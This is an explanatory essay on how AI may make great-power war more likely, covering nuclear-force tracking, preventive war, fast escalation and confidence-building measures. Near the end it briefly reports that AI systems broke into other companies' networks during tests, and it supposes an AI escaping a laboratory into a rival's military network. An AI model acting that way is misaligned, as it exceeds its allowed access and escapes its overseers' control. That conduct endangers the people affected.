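AI probably makes war between the great powers (the United States, Russia and China) somewhat more likely, because it gives each of them new reasons to fear the others. A government may fear that AI will let a rival find and destroy its nuclear weapons, that the rival's AI will soon leave it much weaker than the rival, or that a war would move too fast for its leaders to control. Near-certain nuclear retaliation is still a strong reason not to start such a war deliberately, but it does less to prevent inadvertent escalation once a conventional war has begun.

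### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

Great powers protect their second-strike capability partly by hiding it. Missile silos are fixed, and satellites can photograph them. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire missiles, and they can move between roads and forests. Missile submarines can stay underwater for months.

AI could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to find. Horowitz describes how drones could watch launchers continuously while algorithms combined data from many sensors to follow them almost in real time. At sea, sensors placed in a narrow passage, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through. AI could also suggest where to search. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, set out to collect data about the ocean and train software to track better than people can.

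A rival might react to a tracking system before it worked. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a report's warning that such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective one might be even more dangerous than one that works. This is likely because its owner may gamble on it in a crisis, while the rival still has time to fire first. The article adds that North Korea might respond by building more launchers, and Russia by building weapons that are harder to detect, such as the nuclear torpedo now called Poseidon.

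### Why finding a launcher is not the same as destroying it

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, recognise it, keep track of it, send its location to a weapon and hit it. If each of these five steps works 95 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works only 77 per cent of the time. For the sequence to work 95 per cent of the time, each step has to work 99 per cent of the time. AI helps most with finding, recognising and tracking.

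The launcher can also move while the weapon is on its way. If it travels at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that sighting, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. With a five-minute delay, the area would be about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but the attacker still needs weapons that are close by or that it can redirect in flight. It also has to strike all the launchers at nearly the same time, because any not yet hit could fire. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong, especially if the target is trying to hide, that an attacker would probably hesitate.

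Submarines are even harder to track. Radio signals barely travel through seawater, so an underwater drone that finds a submarine can't easily report its position. The drone also has to stay quiet and carry enough power to keep up. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz argues that monitoring even these would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve. He accepts that the danger would grow if these technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey of researchers, and AI has already advanced much faster than they expected, although this is little evidence of how fast batteries or underwater communication will improve.

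The target can respond too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon's argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far more capable than people. Decoys are one cheap countermeasure. Suppose a state has 20 launchers and adds 80 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real ones. If the attacker has only 50 weapons, each with a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, more than ten real launchers survive on average. Without the decoys, the attacker could aim at least two weapons at each launcher and would probably destroy them all.

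### How many weapons would survive?

Even when an attacker tracks launchers very well, some of a large arsenal survives a strike. Suppose the attacker destroys each launcher with probability k, independently of the others. On average, N × (1 − k) of N launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is kᴺ.

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, an average of 10 launchers in an arsenal of 200 would survive, and the chance of losing them all is roughly 1 in 30,000. In an arsenal of 20, an average of one would survive, and the chance of losing them all is 36 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one.

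The independence assumption matters a great deal because launchers of the same type share equipment and procedures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one flaw exposes every launcher, for example because the attacker can follow a radio signal they all use. In the table, the average chance of destroying each launcher stays at 95 per cent.

| | 200 launchers | 20 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that survive | 10 | 1 |
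| Chance that none survives, if outcomes are independent | 1 in 30,000 | 36% |
| Chance that none survives, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 10% | 39% |
| Chance that no missile gets through, if outcomes are independent and a defence stops 80% of surviving missiles | 13% | 82% |

A shared flaw removes most of the protection that a large arsenal gets from its numbers, but hardly changes the odds for a small one. A state can reduce this risk by keeping several kinds of nuclear forces, since a flaw that exposes its missile trucks is unlikely to expose its submarines.

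Shared failures can also ruin the attack. If the attacker's tracking network works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and fails completely otherwise, ten launchers still survive on average, but either none survives or all 200 do. A 5 per cent chance of retaliation by all 200 should deter almost any attack.

The last row shows why Russia and China might worry about tracking and missile defence together. A defence that could never stop 200 missiles might stop most of the ten that survived a first strike. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that President Trump announced a major expansion of American air and missile defences, the Golden Dome, in January 2025. The calculation assumes one missile per launcher and a defence that works as well in war as in theory. The surviving missiles also deter an attack only if someone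 can still order their launch, which a cyberattack on NC3 might prevent.

### Confident states have less reason to take risks with AI

Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. A confident state gains little from a system that reacts faster but is less reliable, while a state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept lower reliability in exchange for speed.

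American and Russian behaviour fits this claim. Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions. In 2016 the head of the Air Force's nuclear command said he liked having a "man in the loop" on the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons as well as conventional ones. Russia has weaker conventional forces than the United States, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. It has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines, which would be harder to destroy in a first strike because they could stay in the air or at sea for much longer than crewed ones, but would have nobody aboard to correct a mistake.

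We can't tell from these two cases whether confidence explains the difference. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so by numbers alone it should be among the most confident states. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they don't trust their own soldiers to carry out a launch order. Russia's choices could reflect that motive instead. He treats the link between confidence and risk-taking as a prediction to be tested against future evidence.

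If the claim is right, AI-aided tracking can increase the risk of accidental nuclear war even if nobody uses it to attack. If American software began to track Chinese mobile launchers reliably, Chinese leaders would become less confident that they could retaliate. They might turn to launch on warning or automated launch, both of which make a false alarm more dangerous.

The claim also implies that China's nuclear build-up could give Beijing less reason to take risks with AI, because it makes China's forces harder to destroy. But Washington has mainly treated the build-up as a reason to doubt that its own arsenal is large enough. According to Perry World House, this concern and the war in Ukraine were key obstacles to extending New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

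### When a state expects to be weaker later

Even a state that trusts its deterrent may consider war if it expects a rival to overtake it. Powell's model gives a simple condition for such a preventive war, which the earlier example of two weak states buying drones illustrated. Suppose A's chance of winning will fall by d as its rival B grows stronger, and that war costs them a and b. Leaving aside what A would gain from peace in the meantime, it does better to fight now if

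d > a + b.

The right-hand side is the total loss the two sides avoid by not fighting. If it is 0.5, only a shift of more than 50 percentage points in A's chance of winning makes war attractive. If AI halves each side's losses from fighting, a shift of more than 25 points is enough.

But between nuclear powers, cheaper conventional weapons may not reduce the total expected losses by much. Suppose each side expects to lose 0.1 from conventional fighting and 0.2 from the risk of nuclear war, so a + b is 0.6. Halving the conventional losses reduces the total only to 0.5. If leaders came to believe they could destroy most of the enemy's nuclear weapons, and the expected nuclear losses fell to 0.05 for each side, the total would drop to 0.3. Confidence in a first strike could therefore do more than cheap drones to encourage a preventive war between great powers.

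### Would a country go to war to stop a rival's AI?

AI could also cause the shift in power. Some analysts think that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could dominate the world. The change might be sudden, because AI systems that improve their own successors could set off an "intelligence explosion". A government that expected its rival to gain this power might attack the rival's data centres before that happened.

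Such an attack makes sense only if the breakthrough is likely, would do great damage to the attacker's position and is possible to stop. If c is the chance of a breakthrough and s is the chance that an attack prevents it, the condition becomes roughly

c × d × s > a + b.

For example, suppose A thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of a breakthrough that would cut A's odds of winning by 80 points, and that an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. The left-hand side is 0.2, well below the 0.6 in the earlier example. Even if A were certain the breakthrough was coming, the left-hand side would be only 0.4. An attack would look attractive only if A also thought it could avoid most of the nuclear retaliation, which would reduce the right-hand side to 0.3.

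Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Eliminating a rival's programme may not be feasible, since it's unclear whether a cyberattack would work, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but that reason has weakened. Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI wins", and the US announced a joint "Super Intelligence" dialogue in its account of his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping. Politicians who take superintelligence seriously may still be far from willing to risk nuclear war over it.

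The shift in power may also be slower than the advance in AI. Perry World House argues that the important factor is how fast armed forces can absorb the technology, which depends on training, doctrine and routine. Spies might also steal the leading country's methods and shorten its advantage. Most importantly, a country whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack could still resist demands that threatened its existence, even if its rival had much better AI. This would keep d smaller than one would expect from comparing their AI systems.

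A preventive war is still possible. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. It might also misjudge the evidence, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. In their view, China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American policy based on the belief that it is racing could create the fear that makes such a war possible.

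A war over AI might also begin over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. More speculatively, they suggest that advanced AI could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. If it did, it would help to prevent preventive wars, which happen because a rising state can't make a believable promise not to exploit its strength.

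### When a conventional war moves too fast

Armed forces want AI partly to act before an enemy can respond. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, called this operating at "machine speed". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the analyst Paul Scharre said that warfare would probably shift over the next several decades towards swarms of autonomous drones in the air, at sea, under water and on land.

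A government that thinks it could lose a war within hours may worry that it won't have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that this fear could lead it to adopt launch on warning, or to give officers advance authority to fire. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and less on slower deliberation.

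Speed also reduces the chance that leaders can step in before a fight escalates. Suppose they need two hours to establish what has happened and contact the other side, and each exchange of attacks has a 2 per cent chance of hitting something connected to nuclear forces. If an exchange takes an hour, two happen before the leaders talk, and the chance of such a hit is about 4 per cent. If it takes five minutes, 24 happen, and the chance is 38 per cent. Requiring politicians to approve any further escalation would slow the exchanges, but only if commanders recognised which attacks would escalate the fight.

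Equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces makes them hard to recognise, as it does in cyber conflict. A purely conventional war could escalate inadvertently in five steps:

1. The attacker's software proposes radars, communications centres and mobile launchers as targets because they support the enemy's conventional forces.
2. Some of these also have a nuclear role, but this is missing from the software's data.
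3. Commanders approve the attacks, intending only to win the conventional war.
4. The defender loses some of its nuclear weapons or warning systems, and can't tell whether the attacker means to destroy the rest.
5. The defender puts its remaining nuclear forces on alert or gives officers authority to launch, and the attacker may see this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

The pace of the war on Iran shows how quickly the first three steps could happen. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. In a similar campaign against China, they would hit about ten targets with a nuclear role on the first day if 1 per cent of all targets had such a role and nobody had recognised it. At 100 targets a day, hitting those ten would take ten days, and leaders would have more chances to notice the pattern and stop.

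Horowitz gives a reason to be less worried. States already plan for conventional wars to go badly, so their plans for using nuclear weapons allow for stress and short deadlines. A country can lose a conventional campaign quickly and still be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. But he acknowledges that the argument is more complicated when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a conventional war could then damage the nuclear deterrent.

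AI could also help commanders avoid shared sites by checking every proposed target against a list, though the list would be hard to make. A state that told its enemy which sites had nuclear roles would help the enemy avoid them, but would also reveal where to strike to disable the state's nuclear forces. The state would also have an incentive to label ordinary headquarters as nuclear to protect them.

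### RAND's six pathways to war

Burdette and three colleagues at RAND consider these fears and several others in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The last column of the table shows which risk each pathway mainly affects.

| Pathway | How it could cause war | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the balance of power | AI gives a state an advantage that it wants to exploit | Deliberate war |
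| Preventive war | A state attacks before its rival gains an advantage | Deliberate war |
| Lower costs of aggression | Smaller human and material losses make attacking look easier | Deliberate war |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders use foreign aggression to deflect anger about economic or social disruption | Deliberate war |
| Accidental actions | AI takes military action that nobody intended | Inadvertent escalation |
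| Distorted decisions | Wrong or very hawkish advice causes leaders to miscalculate | Deliberate war and inadvertent escalation |

Upheaval at home could lead to war only if leaders' interests differ from their country's. If AI put millions of people out of work, a war might help a government stay in power even though it made everyone else worse off. But a leader looking for a distraction has little reason to choose a nuclear-armed great power, so a war started this way is more likely to be against a weaker country.

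Burdette and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms limit the remaining risk.

Pathways that are each unlikely in any given year can add up to a serious risk over time. If each of the six had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major war in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such war in 20 years would be about 11 per cent. The pathways can also reinforce each other. A government that already fears that its rival will overtake it is more likely to believe a false report of an attack. AI could also contribute to a war without triggering it directly, for example by making a dispute over Taiwan harder to settle.

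### Do RAND's reassurances still hold?

Burdette and colleagues wrote before the events of 2026. Their claim that leaders usually manage crises has held up reasonably well for the great powers, which have not gone to war with each other. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The war on Iran shows that leaders still choose to fight weaker states, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. The war may even make leaders more cautious about relying on AI to win easily, since Arquilla judges that American air power failed there despite using AI.

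The treaties that supported nuclear deterrence have weakened, while arsenals have grown. After New START expired, the May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Perry World House also reports that China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, only the third time it had done so, and that President Macron announced plans in March to enlarge France's arsenal. More warheads make a disarming first strike harder, as the arithmetic above shows, so deterrence of a deliberate all-out attack probably remains strong.

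Deterrence of limited nuclear use is less certain. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a conventional war between great powers. Such options could make an American threat more believable and so prevent a war. But if a war started, leaders who could order a limited nuclear strike might be more willing to use nuclear weapons than leaders whose only choice was a massive attack.

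Human oversight looks like the weakest of the three reassurances. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated across the American armed forces in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

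Biddle's title may overstate how close the two countries came to war, because China might have answered an interception with protests or a limited response. But the case bears directly on RAND's argument, because people wrote the request, circulated the report and planned the operation, and the error still spread. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would not have helped either, since the software was being used for ordinary intelligence work. Either effective checks or luck may explain why the incident did not lead to war.

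The accident pathway also looks more plausible than it did in 2025. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. These were not military systems, and breaking into a company is much easier than penetrating NC3. But a government that detected such an intruder in its military network might think a rival had sent it. American and Chinese security experts have warned that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

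RAND's reasons still support its conclusion about deliberate war between great powers, but they are less reassuring about a crisis that begins with an error. Nuclear deterrence cannot prevent mistakes, because nobody chooses to make them, and crisis management works only if leaders can discover the mistake in time.

### What confidence-building measures could do

Governments can use confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals' actions easier to understand and help them communicate. Horowitz lists four common types: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting those operations or how ready forces are to fight. These measures are usually less formal than arms control and require less trust.

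In September 2026 the United States and China took up new measures of this kind for AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) describes an American proposal for a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. In its account of the summit that month, the United States announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving superintelligence. China said in its account that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

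AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary described an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is no more precise. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding might not prevent another case like the Chinese ship incident, in which humans were also involved.

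An incident channel would be most useful against accidents and fast escalation, if governments used it early. Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and enters a Chinese military network. If China finds it first, Chinese leaders have little reason to believe an American claim that it was an accident, because the United States would say the same after a deliberate attack. The claim is much more believable if the United States reports the intrusion before China finds it, since a deliberate attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by reporting it.

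For example, suppose Chinese leaders would otherwise think there was a 50 per cent chance such an intrusion was deliberate. If Washington would report 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks before China noticed them, an early report should lower their estimate to 11 per cent. The channel therefore depends on the laboratory detecting the escape and telling its government quickly.

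Horowitz proposes a broader autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notifications and shared information to reduce misunderstandings between the two navies, though he thinks it lowered the risk of accidental conflict only slightly. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about their deployed autonomous systems, so that a rival would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. It would probably work best in peacetime, because a state at war would have a strong incentive to blame an intentional attack on faulty software, and an outside observer can't see how autonomous a drone is.

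These measures do much less to reduce the fear of falling behind. Lonergan points out that the proposed dialogue would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that it has no means of enforcement or verification. Talks could correct an exaggerated belief about a rival's progress. But if the rival really were close to a breakthrough, learning this could make a preventive attack more tempting, because better information doesn't make the rival's promises enforceable.

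Easing a state's fear of losing its nuclear deterrent requires limits on what armed forces do. The United States and China could, for example, agree not to use underwater drones to follow each other's missile submarines. The agreement would be hard to verify because a submarine's crew might not notice a drone. A state that expected to benefit from tracking would also have little reason to give it up. In the meantime, each state can reduce the danger on its own by adding decoys, using several kinds of launcher and separating nuclear command links from conventional ones.

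States with the least secure forces may be the least willing to agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Horowitz notes that a state worried about losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war may decide that an automatic trigger is worth the risk of an accident. An agreement among powers confident in their forces would reduce the risk between them, but it could leave out the states most likely to automate launch.

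Sharing information about AI also carries a military risk, because a country that explains how it prevents its software from failing may help a rival build more reliable weapons. Horowitz suggests starting with measures that improve safety without improving capability, as permissive action links did for nuclear weapons. These locks prevent anyone without the right code from using a weapon but don't make it more powerful, so a state can share them with less worry. He acknowledges that the equivalent for AI is still unclear, since methods that make software more dependable usually make it more useful in war as well.
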